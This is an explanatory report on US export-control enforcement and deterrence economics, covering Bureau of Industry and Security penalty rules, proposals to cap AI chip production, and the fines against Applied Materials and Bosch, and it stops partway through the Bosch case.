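# Export-control penalties against ZTE, Seagate and TSMC, and what they imply for enforcing limits on AI chip production

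## Export controls, chip quotas and the use of past penalties as a guide

An export control is a rule that requires a seller to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge to another country or to a particular buyer. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Department of Commerce, handles most export controls. It writes the detailed rules, decides on licence applications and penalises companies that ship without permission. Its rules cover "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses, for reasons including national security, nuclear non-proliferation and crime control. Advanced chips are among these items, and the policy on them changes often. In January 2026, for example, BIS eased licensing for sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200, a processor for AI work, according to a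 client note from the law firm Mayer Brown, *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026).

Some export controls apply to particular items, and others apply to particular buyers. The Entity List is the BIS list of organisations to which nobody may sell controlled goods without a licence. A committee of officials from the departments of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy, and where appropriate the Treasury, decides which organisations to list. It needs "reasonable cause to believe" that an organisation has acted against American national security or foreign policy interests, a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics group, was added to the list in May 2019, and BIS later fined one of its suppliers (BIS, 2023).

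After Huawei was listed, factories outside the United States could still supply it with goods they made abroad. The foreign direct product rule addresses this by extending US export controls to certain goods made abroad with US technology or equipment. The version that BIS applied to Huawei from 17 August 2020 covers a sale only if the seller knows that a listed Huawei company is a party to it, whether as buyer, middleman or final user. The goods must also come from a plant, or a major component of a plant, that is itself the direct product of specified US technology or software.

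A disk drive assembled in Asia can therefore need an American licence because of the machinery that produced it, even if it contains no American parts. John Sonderman, then BIS's director of export enforcement, told companies selling to listed buyers under this rule to evaluate their entire manufacturing process, down to the technology behind the essential tools.

The same reasoning applies to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest contract chipmaker, because its chipmaking equipment includes US technology. Reuters explained in April 2025 that TSMC's Taiwanese factories therefore need a US licence to make chips for Huawei, or certain advanced chips for any customer in China.

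A company that breaks these rules risks both a fine and a denial order, a BIS order that bars it from any dealing in goods, software or technology subject to US export rules. BIS often suspends part of a penalty, which means the suspended fine or denial order takes effect only if the company breaks the terms of its settlement.

### What a chipmaker produces

Most companies that sell AI chips do not make them. Nvidia, for example, designs its chips and pays a foundry, a company that manufactures other companies' designs, to produce them. The foundry builds many copies of a circuit on a silicon disc called a wafer, then cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. The campaign group PauseAI notes in its supply-chain guide that a die still needs packaging after it leaves the factory. A finished package may hold one die or several. An AI accelerator is a chip package built to train or run AI models.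 It usually combines processor dies with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep the processors working. A limit has to specify which of these units it counts, because a cap of one million accelerators permits two million processor dies if each package holds two.

Very few companies can do this work. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists them: TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processor dies and dominates the advanced packaging that AI accelerators need; three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make high-bandwidth memory; and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. This concentration is the main reason people think a limit on production could work, because inspectors would have only a handful of sites to watch.

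AI chips are a small part of an advanced foundry's output. *Measured from the feed* (2026) cites figures indicating that the four largest AI chip designers took about 90% of the world's advanced packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced processor dies. Most of the other dies went into products such as phones. A penalty that shut down a foundry would therefore mostly affect customers who had nothing to do with AI accelerators, and a government would have to weigh that before imposing it.

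Demand is also strong enough that a foundry could probably sell every accelerator it made above a limit, and at a good price. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) found that technology executives planning new computing capacity consistently name chip manufacturing as the bottleneck. It quotes a manager at Broadcom, which designs Google's AI chips, as saying that TSMC is reaching the limits of its production capacity.

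### Proposals to cap production

A chip quota here means an agreed upper limit on how many AI accelerators a firm or country may produce in a given period. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements and found that only two included caps on chip production. Koopmanschap co-authored one of the two. Proposals to track chips after production are much more common.

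*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all mental tasks. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that restricts AI training and tracks AI chips. Article VI would require monitoring of chip factories from fabrication through to assembly, and would halt AI chip production at any site where monitoring is not feasible or not in place. The quota is in paragraph 7 of the article, under which the coalition's Executive Council "may impose limits on total annual production of AI chips", so that no country can build up enough spare capacity to leave the agreement and race ahead.

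The paragraph doesn't set a number for the limit, which is meant to leave room to replace ageing chips and expand modestly for approved uses. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide from the research group Epoch AI. If we assume for illustration that those chips last four years on average and wear out at an even rate, replacement alone would take about five million a year. Scher and colleagues say only that an AI chip typically lasts a few years. They also describe a fallback if monitoring fails, which is to ban the production of new AI chips entirely.

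The draft's provisions on punishment are aimed at governments. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) lists the possible consequences when the Executive Council confirms a violation: more monitoring, further restrictions on AI activity, the surrender of AI hardware, or a call for sanctions. The council may also recommend "protective actions", which begin with trade restrictions and visa bans and extend, in extreme cases, to cyber or military operations against facilities developing superintelligence. The list includes no fines on chipmakers and no schedule tying the size of a penalty to the size of an overrun. The council starts with two members and decides by unanimous consensus, so a penalty on the United States or China would seem to need the vote of the country at fault.

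Scher and colleagues point to the Chemical Weapons Convention as an example of how a treaty can reach private companies. After the United States ratified it, Congress passed an implementing law in 1998, and the Department of Commerce wrote regulations that bound American firms. If a chip agreement followed that route, companies would be penalized under national law, and in the United States the penalties might well come from the Department of Commerce, which houses BIS. TSMC would be harder to cover because Taiwan could not easily sign such a treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement under which Taiwan, though outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, admits international nuclear inspectors through a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

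The other proposal with a production cap covers companies in more detail. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose that governments agree on what counts as a high-performance AI chip and then allot production quotas to their own manufacturers. Governments would coordinate the quotas through an international agreement or an alliance of chip-producing countries. The proposal draws on the US Drug Enforcement Administration, which sets yearly production quotas for controlled substances based on expected legitimate need, and on OPEC, the oil producers' cartel. A chipmaker would need a licence to manufacture above a set threshold. It would log each batch of wafers in a tamper-proof record, and inspectors would compare the log with what the factory made and shipped.

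For a manufacturer that exceeds its quota or falsifies its data, Al Ramiah and colleagues list four kinds of sanction:

- suspension or loss of the production licence
- fines or civil penalties
- a blacklist that cuts the firm off from critical inputs such as lithography tools and design software
- exclusion from public contracts or from regulated markets

They give no amounts for any of them. When they discuss cloud companies that fail to check who their customers are, they do cite the $1.3 billion that the US Treasury fined TD Bank in 2024 for similar failures in banking. That fine shows that a government can penalize a large company heavily for poor compliance, but a chipmaker could learn very little from it about how much it would be fined for making an extra hundred thousand accelerators.

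Research on verifying limits on chip production has gone further than research on punishing violations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes using inspectors, cameras and staff interviews inside chip factories to confirm that a plant has the capacity its owner declares and is not producing without authorisation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates monitoring and equipment restrictions as usable now and comprehensive production controls as feasible in the near term. These ratings don't cover how to penalise a firm caught making too many chips.

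Several better-known plans limit something other than chip production. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a ceiling on the computing power used to develop an AI system, regardless of how many chips exist. The "Secure Chips Agreement" in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would restrict exports of advanced AI chips to states that do not meet international safeguards. The United States briefly adopted export quotas in its AI Diffusion Framework of 2025. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, these included country-by-country allocations for AI chip exports to most of the world. The framework did not limit how many chips a foundry could make. The Trump administration repealed it in May 2025, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) soon considered possible replacements.

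Recent American bills also target activities other than chip production. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, would prohibit superintelligent systems and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules in place. Senator Sanders's earlier *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would stop construction of new data centres. Outside Congress, the most detailed recent plan is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says the plan relies on chip regulation that lets both countries know where all the AI chips are. One participant in an online discussion of the scenario preferred a version built on "heavy restrictions on compute supply", which is closer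 to a quota.

### Why export-control cases are the nearest record

No chip quota exists, and there is no sign that one is close. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) notes that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all called for slower development of frontier AI. President Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that the executive behind the proposal concedes that a verifiable limit between the United States and China may not be achievable.

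Nobody has ever been punished for making too many AI chips, so any estimate of what penalty a government could credibly threaten has to draw on similar cases. Export-control cases are among the closest, because they involve the same supply chain and, in one instance, the company that a quota would restrict most. The penalties in these cases also included fines and the loss of critical inputs, two sanctions that Al Ramiah and colleagues list without giving amounts.

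The most relevant cases involve ZTE, Seagate and TSMC. In 2017 ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, agreed to a large settlement over banned sales, and in 2018 it temporarily lost access to its American suppliers. In 2023 Seagate, an American maker of disk drives, accepted a $300 million fine for selling to Huawei. TSMC is the only one of the three that makes AI chips. Reuters reported in April 2025 that it could face a penalty of $1 billion or more over dies that it made for Sophgo, another Chinese company, and that matched one found in a Huawei AI processor.

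Past export-control penalties are an imperfect guide to enforcing a chip quota, whichever cases are chosen. Export violations involve sales to forbidden buyers, whereas chips made in excess of a quota would be sold to acceptable ones. Such a buyer, perhaps a large American technology company, might lobby on the violator's behalf. The past cases also involve one government enforcing its own law, while a quota would rest on an agreement between rival governments.

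The published settlements are also a selective guide, because they cover only companies that BIS caught and chose to pursue, and they don't show how many it missed. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) observes that China's long history of smuggling American technology has rarely led to criminal or civil penalties. Violations of a quota might be easier to detect, because an inspector inside a foundry can count wafers, while BIS has had to find out where a product went after the sale.

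## How large a penalty must be to deter

Deterrence depends as much on how often BIS catches violations as on the size of its fines. A $300 million fine is a serious threat if it follows every violation, but may be a weak one if it follows only one in fifty. Economists have a standard way of combining the two factors, which the survey article *law, public enforcement of* (Polinsky and Shavell 2008) traces to Jeremy Bentham in 1789. The modern version comes from Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), in which people commit an offence when they expect to do better from it than from any other use of their time and resources.

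### The deterrence condition

Suppose a firm can gain G from an unlawful sale. The authority catches and fines it with probability p, and the fine is F. If a caught firm keeps its gain, it ends up with G − F with probability p and with G the rest of the time. Its average result is:

p(G − F) + (1 − p)G = G − pF

The threat deters the firm when the expected fine, pF, exceeds the gain, G, because the sale then loses money on average. Becker's formula has the same structure, in which the offender keeps the income from the offence and pays the fine out of it. If the authority also confiscates the gain, a caught firm loses F. The average result is then (1 − p)G − pF, and the condition becomes p(F + G) > G.

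G is the extra profit the firm makes over its best lawful alternative. A firm that could have sold the same goods to a permitted buyer at nearly the same price gains very little by breaking the law, however large the sale. The probability p is the chance that a violation is both detected and punished. If an authority detects half of all violations and fines two in five of the firms it detects, p is 20%. The condition assumes the firm is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about the average outcome.

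Cases of different sizes are easier to compare when the fine and the gain are expressed as multiples of the transaction value, V, which is the value of the unlawful sales. The fine is F = kV, where k is the penalty multiple, and the gain is G = mV, where m is roughly the profit margin on those sales. The condition pF > G then becomes pkV > mV, or p > m/k. The ratio m/k is the break-even detection probability, the chance of being caught and fined at which a violation stops being profitable on average. If the authority also confiscates the gain, the break-even probability falls to m/(k + m).

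A hypothetical firm that sells $100 million of goods to a banned buyer and makes $20 million on them has a profit margin, m, of 0.2.

| Penalty multiple (k) | Fine | Break-even probability if the firm keeps its gain | Break-even probability if the authority confiscates the gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | $10 million | None: the sale pays even if detection is certain | 67% |
| 0.5 | $50 million | 40% | 29% |
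| 1 | $100 million | 20% | 17% |
| 2 | $200 million | 10% | 9% |

Confiscation makes a big difference when the fine is small and almost none when it is large. The firm's profit margin matters as much as the multiple used to set the fine. If the firm had made a $40 million profit on the same sales, every figure in the third column would double, so a fine that deters low-margin sellers may not deter a high-margin one.

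Shapira and Zingales (2026), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, studied the chemical company DuPont, which emitted the toxic chemical PFOA, also known as C8, for six decades. An earlier summary of the research, *Is Pollution Value Maximizing?* (2017), calculated that managers who foresaw every later legal liability would still have preferred to pollute if they put the chance of getting caught below 19%. That break-even point implies a legal bill, adjusted for delay, of about five times the cost of stopping the pollution. Nobody can check what odds the managers had in mind, but 3M, which also used PFOA, escaped liability on that scale, so a guess below 19% would not have been foolish.

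### Four ways to measure a fine

People describe the size of a fine in at least four ways: in dollars, or as a share of the transaction value, the profit from the violation, or the firm's yearly profit. Suppose the invented firm above pays a $50 million fine and normally earns a profit of $5 billion a year. The fine is then 50% of the transaction value, 250% of the profit from the violation, and 1% of the firm's yearly profit, or about four days' worth. An official and a critic could therefore truthfully describe the same fine as large or small, depending on which measure they chose.

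For deterrence, the most informative of these measures is the fine as a share of the profit from the violation. It equals k/m, the reciprocal of the break-even probability. A fine of 250% of the gain therefore deters if the chance of paying it is above 40%. The firm's yearly income doesn't appear in this condition, so a large and a small company that are both risk-neutral and face the same gain, fine and odds should make the same choice. Income still matters because it limits what a firm can pay and probably affects whether the board takes notice. "Income" can also mean either revenue or net profit, and a fine looks much smaller against revenue.

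A fine can be large in dollars but small relative to a company's revenue. *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, an empirical study in the *Texas Law Review*, examined American federal prosecutions of public companies from 2001 to 2018. Of 272 parent companies, 51 had faced more than one prosecution. These repeat offenders paid larger fines on average than one-time offenders ($256 million against $122 million), but much smaller fines relative to revenue (0.55% against 19.28%). The study interprets this as a sign that large companies get off lightly, because a bigger company can usually do more harm and has to spend more on compliance. It acknowledges that the smaller companies may have committed larger crimes for their size. The figures don't include what each company earned from its offence, so they can't show whether large companies were punished too lightly.

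*Cutting Corners or Saving Lives?* (2026) puts Pfizer's total government penalties from 1991 to 2021 at $4.8 billion, about 9% of a single year's revenue, and concludes that this is too little to prevent future misconduct. That may well be right, but the paper lacks the figure needed to support it, which is the profit from the misconduct. Comparing three decades of penalties with one year's revenue also makes the yearly burden look heavier than it was.

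### Fines based on gain and fines based on harm

An authority can base a fine on the violator's gain or on the harm the violation caused. Polinsky and Shavell's survey gives the classic formula for a harm-based fine. If the harm is h and p is fixed, the best fine is h/p, because the expected fine then equals the harm. A firm will then commit the violation only if its gain exceeds the harm, which is the right result in this theory. A gain-based fine aims to stop the violation altogether, so it must exceed G/p.

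Gain-based and harm-based fines can differ greatly. If a sale earns the seller $20 million, causes $300 million of harm and has a 25% chance of leading to a fine, the gain-based fine needs to be just over $80 million and the harm-based fine is $1.2 billion.

With perfect information, a penalty based on either the seller's gain or the harm would stop a sale like this one. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim*, examined what happens when the authority makes mistakes. If the penalty is based on gain, and the authority estimates a $1,000 gain at $950, the offender still profits by $50 and will go ahead however great the harm. A similar mistake in a penalty based on harm rarely matters, because the harm in the cases worth preventing is usually well above the gain.

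They illustrated this with a million imaginary people whose gains and harms are each spread evenly from $1 to $100. Errors of up to $1 in measuring both gain and harm reduced social welfare by 32% under gain-based liability and by less than 1% under harm-based liability. When the error in measuring harm could be as large as $25, harm-based liability reduced welfare by only 4%.

This result favours harm-based fines only if the authority can estimate the harm reasonably well. Officials can plausibly do that for a polluted river, but it is much harder for an export violation, where they would have to put a price on a rival state's improved military or computing capacity. As a compromise that avoids this problem, Polinsky and Shavell suggest charging the estimated gain plus a margin large enough to cover likely underestimates. American export law instead ties its maximum fine for large cases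 to the transaction value, which measures neither gain nor harm.

Whichever basis the authority uses, the fine should rise with the size of the violation, so that a firm that has already decided to break the rule still has a reason to break it by less. Economists call this marginal deterrence. Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025), in *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement*, show how a flat fine can fail. In their numerical example, an unregulated firm devotes 36% of its resources to a harmful activity. The authority then imposes a fixed fine on any firm above a set threshold. At moderate thresholds, the firm cuts back to the permitted level. But tightening the threshold below 10% without changing the fine increases the harm, because obeying then costs the firm more than the fine, so it returns to 36% and pays.

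### Delay and payment by instalments

A firm usually pays its fine years after the sale and can invest the money in the meantime. Comparing the fine with the firm's gain from the sale therefore requires discounting the fine to the date of the sale, by dividing it by (1 + r)^t, where r is the yearly return the firm can earn and t is the number of years between the sale and the payment.

In the invented case, if the firm earns a 10% annual return, a $50 million fine paid five years after the sale is worth only $31 million at the time of the sale. If the authority lets the firm pay in five yearly instalments of $10 million, starting in the fifth year, the fine is worth about $26 million. The gain is still $20 million, so the break-even probability rises from 40% for an immediate fine to 64% for a single delayed payment and 77% for the instalments. An authority can cancel this effect by adding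 interest at the firm's rate of return.

Atkinson's *Profiting from Pollution* (2023) rebuilds the computer program that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses to calculate what a firm gains by complying late. In one example, a plant that should have installed pollution controls in 2000 waited until 2010 and paid $1 million. Installing them on time would have cost about $708,000, but at typical corporate returns the firm needed to set aside only $426,003 in 2000 to have $1 million in 2010. The delay therefore saved it about $282,000 in 2000, which had grown to about $662,000 by 2010. A fine below that amount leaves the firm better off for having broken the law.

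The mining company ASARCO was in this position when it settled with the EPA in 2015 over a copper smelter in Arizona. It paid a $4.5 million penalty and agreed to spend $9 million on local environmental projects. Atkinson estimates, using the EPA's method, that ASARCO had gained about $32.6 million by delaying compliance, which left it some $19 million ahead. This estimate is probably too low, because it counts only the four years from the formal complaint to the settlement, while the violation began in 2005 and ASARCO did not fully comply until 2019. Using the longer period and the actual construction costs, Atkinson puts the gain at up to $185 million.

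### Who decides, who pays and what they expect

So far the firm has been a single decision-maker that knows the odds, but in a real company managers make the decisions and shareholders pay the fines. Polinsky and Shavell don't think this changes much in principle. A company that faces an expected fine equal to the harm has good reason to use contracts and monitoring to keep its staff from causing that harm. How the authority splits a fine between company and employee doesn't matter if the two can shift the cost between them by contract. It does matter when the employee can't afford the fine, and Polinsky and Shavell see a role for prison in such cases.

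*Corporate Crime and Punishment* is more sceptical that shareholders will police companies. An investor with a tiny stake has little reason to do so, especially over offences that may be years old by the time of the fine. Share prices fall when prosecutors file charges, but they usually recover quickly and tend to rise when the fine is announced, presumably because the uncertainty is over.

Admati and colleagues have nearly the opposite worry, that shareholders control managers too well. In their model, the company sets the manager's share of profits to get the most profitable behaviour, including profitable misconduct. Without a fine, misconduct takes up 36% of the company's resources. A modest fine that rises with the amount of misconduct would cut that to 26% if the manager's contract stayed the same. But the company responds by giving the manager a slightly larger stake, which brings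 misconduct back up to 30%. Companies can similarly weaken fines on managers themselves by paying them more or covering their losses.

This is a serious objection to modest fines but not much of one to the deterrence condition, because in the same model a fine that takes away all the profit from misconduct eliminates the misconduct whatever the contract says. *Does joint liability reduce cheating in contests with agency problems?* (2025) reaches a compatible result in a different setting, where contestants cheat and their managers can share the fine. Shifting part of the liability to managers can increase cheating when fines are low, but never when they are high.

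Views also differ on how to treat firms that confess. Polinsky and Shavell would charge them slightly less than the expected fine, pF, or just under $20 million in the hypothetical case with a $50 million fine and a 40% chance of paying it. Firms would then prefer to confess, and deterrence would barely weaken. Admati and colleagues note that actual discounts can be much larger, up to a complete waiver, and show that generous terms can increase misconduct by making it more profitable. The two positions are consistent because a waiver is far below pF.

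Settlements also weaken deterrence. A firm settles because it prefers the settlement to a trial, so the threat it faced before the violation was milder than the law suggests. Polinsky and Shavell note that the state may be able to compensate by raising penalties.

Firms may also misjudge p, and they act on the chance they believe in. Polinsky and Shavell observe that this belief may lag behind the true chance, so an agency that hires more inspectors may wait years for the benefit. The true chance is also hard to know. Admati and colleagues cite an estimate by Dyck, Morse and Zingales that only about a third of frauds at large public companies ever come to light. At that rate, if detection always leads to a fine, the fine must exceed three times the gain if a caught firm keeps the gain, or twice the gain if the gain is confiscated. To deter a firm that believes its chance of being fined is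 10%, the fine must exceed ten times the gain, or nine times with confiscation.

### Certainty against severity

Doubling the fine has the same effect on the condition pF > G as doubling the chance of paying it. Becker showed that the cheapest policy against risk-neutral offenders is therefore a very small chance of a very large fine, because inspectors cost money and large fines cost little more to collect than small ones.

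People with experience of the courts have long believed that certainty of punishment deters more than severity. Becker showed that if a given percentage increase in the probability of punishment deters more than the same percentage increase in the penalty, offenders must on balance like risk, because a rarer, harsher penalty is a bigger gamble. Early estimates for seven serious crimes, including burglary and robbery, usually found that probability had the larger effect. This may not carry over to large companies, whose managers have much more to lose than a burglar does and may be wary of risk.

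For companies, the better argument for certainty of punishment is that fines can't rise indefinitely. At a 1% chance of being fined, the hypothetical firm would have to face a fine of more than $2 billion for $100 million of sales to be deterred. Few legal systems would allow such a fine, many firms couldn't pay it, and officials might well refuse to impose it for fear of hurting innocent employees and customers. Becker noted that judges and juries may become less willing to convict as punishments get harsher, in which case a larger fine lowers the chance of being fined. Once the fine reaches its practical limit, only better detection can increase deterrence in this calculation.

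### What studies of companies have found

Atkinson's article is the most direct test of whether actual fines exceed the gains from violations. It covers civil court cases that the federal government brought under the Clean Air Act against fixed sites such as power plants and refineries. In 36% of them, the violation was profitable even after the fine. Almost all of the largest violations were profitable. To remove the gains, total penalties would have to be four times larger according to one passage in the article and five times larger according to another. In every profitable case, the EPA had the legal authority to impose a larger penalty.

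All the firms in this sample had been caught, so low odds of detection can't explain the result. The fines were smaller than the gains, as in the top row of the table above. The finding holds up fairly well under different assumptions about what firms earn on the money they save. According to Atkinson's summary of the article, more than 30% of violations are still profitable at a return of 5% a year, and fines and gains balance overall only if the return falls to 1.1%. Atkinson also cites work by Jonathan Karpoff and colleagues that found no meaningful reputational penalty for environmental violations, though a company that depends on government licences or a few large customers might have more to fear from damage to its reputation.

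It is easier to show that fines are too small than that larger ones would change behaviour. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 106 studies of legal and administrative measures against corporate offending. New or changed laws had a small deterrent effect on companies. The evidence on punitive sanctions, which include fines, arrests and the likelihood of prosecution, was too mixed to support a conclusion. Combining several measures had a small but consistent effect. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as low. Older studies were more likely to find effects, possibly because their designs were weaker.

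*What Works?*, a later analysis (Schell-Busey and Simpson, 2016), pooled 80 effect estimates from 58 studies. Among measures used alone, only regulatory policy, such as regular inspections, had a significant deterrent effect on companies, and that effect varied with the type of study. Combinations of measures again deterred more consistently. *In Search of Donald Campbell*, an essay in reply, called the conclusions credible within the considerable limits of the data and singled out inspections as important because they raise the chance of detection.

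Most of the fines that researchers have been able to study may have been too small to deter, as many of those in Atkinson's sample were, so these reviews don't show that larger fines would fail. They do give an authority a reason to spend money on inspectors as well as raising its fines. Inspections also give the authority a better estimate of p, which it needs to judge whether its fines are large enough.

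## The legal ceiling on fines and what moves a fine below it

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 caps the civil fine BIS can impose for each violation at a fixed sum or twice the transaction value, whichever is greater. The fixed sum was originally $300,000, according to BIS's *Administrative and Enforcement Provisions* (2024). The Commerce Department adjusts it for inflation, and eCFR's *Civil Monetary Penalty Adjustments for Inflation* puts it at $374,474 from January 2025. It did not rise in 2026, probably because the government made no cost-of-living adjustment that year, which is the reason the Federal Maritime Commission (2026) gave for freezing its own maximum fines.

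The fixed sum is the higher limit only for sales below about $187,000. A company that ships a $1,000 part without a licence could in principle be fined 374 times the part's value, but the fine on a $100 million sale can't exceed twice the sale's value. At that maximum, a seller with a 50% profit margin still comes out ahead on average if its chance of being fined is below 25%.

Separately, the Act allows a criminal fine of up to $1 million per violation and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. A general federal sentencing law also lets courts fine an offender up to twice the gain or loss from a crime, which in a large case can far exceed $1 million. Prosecutors have to prove that the violation was wilful, whereas BIS can fine a company for an honest mistake.

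### How BIS arrives at a figure

Many cases end in settlements, and BIS publishes guidelines on the fines it seeks in them. Officials first decide whether a case calls for a fine. If the violation was a minor or good-faith error, they may close the case or send a warning letter. If it was more serious but did no grave harm to national security, they may impose a suspended denial order with conditions such as staff training, instead of a fine.

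If officials want a fine, they work out the transaction value from invoices, shipping papers and customs filings. If they can't determine it from those documents, they can use the market value of the goods or the economic benefit to the seller.

The director of BIS's enforcement office then decides whether the case is "egregious", meaning a particularly serious violation that needs a strong response. The director looks mainly at whether the company acted wilfully or recklessly, how much its managers knew, and how much the sale undermined the purposes of the controls. A sale that could strengthen a foreign military would count heavily.

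The starting amount, which BIS calls the base penalty, depends on that decision and on whether the company reported the violation itself. For sales large enough that the ceiling is twice the transaction value, the limits on the starting amount work out as these multiples of the transaction value:

| | Company reported itself | BIS found out another way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not egregious | Up to 0.5 | Up to 1 |
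| Egregious | Up to 1 | Up to 2 |

Officials can start below these limits and then adjust the amount to fit the case, but they cannot take the fine above the statutory ceiling. Concealment, earlier violations and prior warnings raise the fine. Prompt correction lowers it, as do exceptional cooperation, such as helping BIS investigate someone else, and evidence that BIS would probably have granted a licence if the company had asked. The company's compliance programme can raise or lower the fine, depending on how good it was at the time.

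The guidelines once gave percentages for some of these adjustments, including a reduction of up to 25% for a first offence. BIS removed the percentages in September 2024 because companies treated them as entitlements. One drawback is that outsiders can no longer reconstruct a fine from the published facts. They can only compare it with the four limits and guess how BIS classified the case.

The same rule removed BIS's caps on the starting amount in non-egregious cases, which were $125,000 per violation if the company reported itself and $250,000 if it did not. Under those caps, a company that disclosed an unlawful $100 million sale would have paid at most $125,000, or 0.125% of the sale.

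In either category, a company that reports its own violation halves the maximum starting amount of its fine. If BIS would otherwise charge the full amount, reporting saves the company money on average only if BIS had a better than even chance of finding out anyway. Polinsky and Shavell advise charging a confessing firm slightly less than its expected fine, which would require a much larger discount wherever detection is unlikely.

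Since 2024, BIS has also treated a deliberate decision not to report a significant violation as an aggravating factor, which could help turn an ordinary case into an egregious one. If a company faces a fine of half the transaction value for reporting now, or a possible fine of twice the value later, reporting gives it the lower expected fine when the chance of detection is above 25%. Self-reporting can also help a company avoid prosecution.

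### Applied Materials: a fine at the ceiling

Applied Materials, a Californian company with revenue of $25.8 billion in 2022, is one of the world's largest makers of chipmaking equipment. Its products include ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into a silicon wafer to change how it conducts electricity. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), a partly state-owned Chinese foundry, was a major customer and bought about $1.4 billion of the company's tools between 2016 and 2020. The following account comes from BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea*, in which the company admitted the conduct.

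In spring 2020, Applied Materials began planning in case the US government restricted sales to SMIC. Until then, it had built the main modules of its implanters in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and shipped them directly to China. Under a new "dual-build" process, workers in Gloucester would partly build the modules and send them, with the remaining parts, to the company's subsidiary in South Korea, which would finish the modules, test them and ship them to SMIC.

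On 25 September 2020, BIS informed the company by letter that it now needed a licence to sell certain items to SMIC because of the risk of military use. The next day, a manager told staff to go into "hyper drive" on the Korean plan. BIS put SMIC on the Entity List that December, which extended the licence requirement to everything subject to US export rules.

Applied Materials applied for more than 100 licences for SMIC between 2020 and 2022. But it worried that BIS would take too long to decide and that SMIC would turn to foreign competitors. Losing the implanter business would have cost it $112 million to $150 million in revenue a year, and it estimated that losing SMIC altogether would cost more than $1 billion a year. The first Korean shipment left in March 2021.

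The company's trade compliance group had concluded that the work in South Korea "substantially transformed" the equipment, making it a foreign product that didn't need a licence. The group wrote a checklist based largely on hours of labour, and staff used it to override the automatic blocks the company's software placed on SMIC orders. But substantial transformation is a customs-law test that does not appear in the export regulations. BIS treated the equipment as American throughout, because production began in Massachusetts and nearly all the parts came from there. Some of the modules were only stored in South Korea before going on to China.

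BIS's charges covered 54 completed shipments worth $118,450,150 and two attempted ones worth $3.9 million each, for a total of $126,250,150. The fine was $252,500,300, exactly twice that total. BIS (2026) called it the maximum allowed by statute and its second-highest penalty ever. The attempted shipments counted at full value, although SMIC never received that equipment, so the fine was about 2.1 times the value of what arrived.

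Applied Materials had 30 days to pay. It also has to complete two audits of its exports to China. BIS imposed a three-year denial order that will take effect only if the company fails to pay or to finish the audits. The compliance staff and senior executives responsible for the shipments no longer work at the company.

BIS did not publish its calculation, but the guidelines allow a starting amount of twice the value only in an egregious case that the company did not report itself, so BIS very probably put the case in that category. BIS had reason to treat it as egregious because it had warned the company in writing, senior leaders backed the Korean route, and the company used that route for a single restricted customer.

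However, BIS accepted that Applied Materials had misunderstood the law, and it did not allege that anyone knew the shipments were illegal. The company also said, according to Particle News, that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had closed their investigations without action. The legal question was not simple either. The law firm Fenwick explains that equipment made abroad generally fell under the rules at the time only if more than 25% of it was controlled American content. Another firm, ArentFox Schiff, thinks the settlement leaves significant questions about goods that companies assemble abroad from American components.

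Applied Materials had reason to settle for the maximum fine even though it had an arguable defence. The maximum applies to each violation, and BIS generally charges only one violation per transaction when a case settles early. If the company had fought, BIS could have added charges, each with its own ceiling, and sought a denial order that took effect immediately. Such an order would have been far worse than the fine, which was roughly 1% of one year's revenue, because the company builds machines in Massachusetts and earns about 90% of its revenue abroad.

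### Bosch: half the value of the sales

Bosch, the German engineering group, paid a much lower multiple in June 2026. Two of its German subsidiaries had sold Huawei about $70.4 million of motion and pressure sensors and $1.9 million of automotive software without licences between September 2020 and September 2024. BIS's *Order Relating to Robert Bosch GmbH* (2026) covers 109 violations totalling $72,369,361. The fine was $36,184,680, half that total to the dollar.

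The sensors were made in Germany, but the foreign direct product rule covered them because of the equipment used to make them. In August 2020, a compliance employee wrongly advised the sensor subsidiary that products with less than 25% American content were unaffected. The employee had confused the test for American content with the test for American production technology. Bosch had more than 400,000 employees at the time, and only one of its American compliance staff worked mainly on US export controls.

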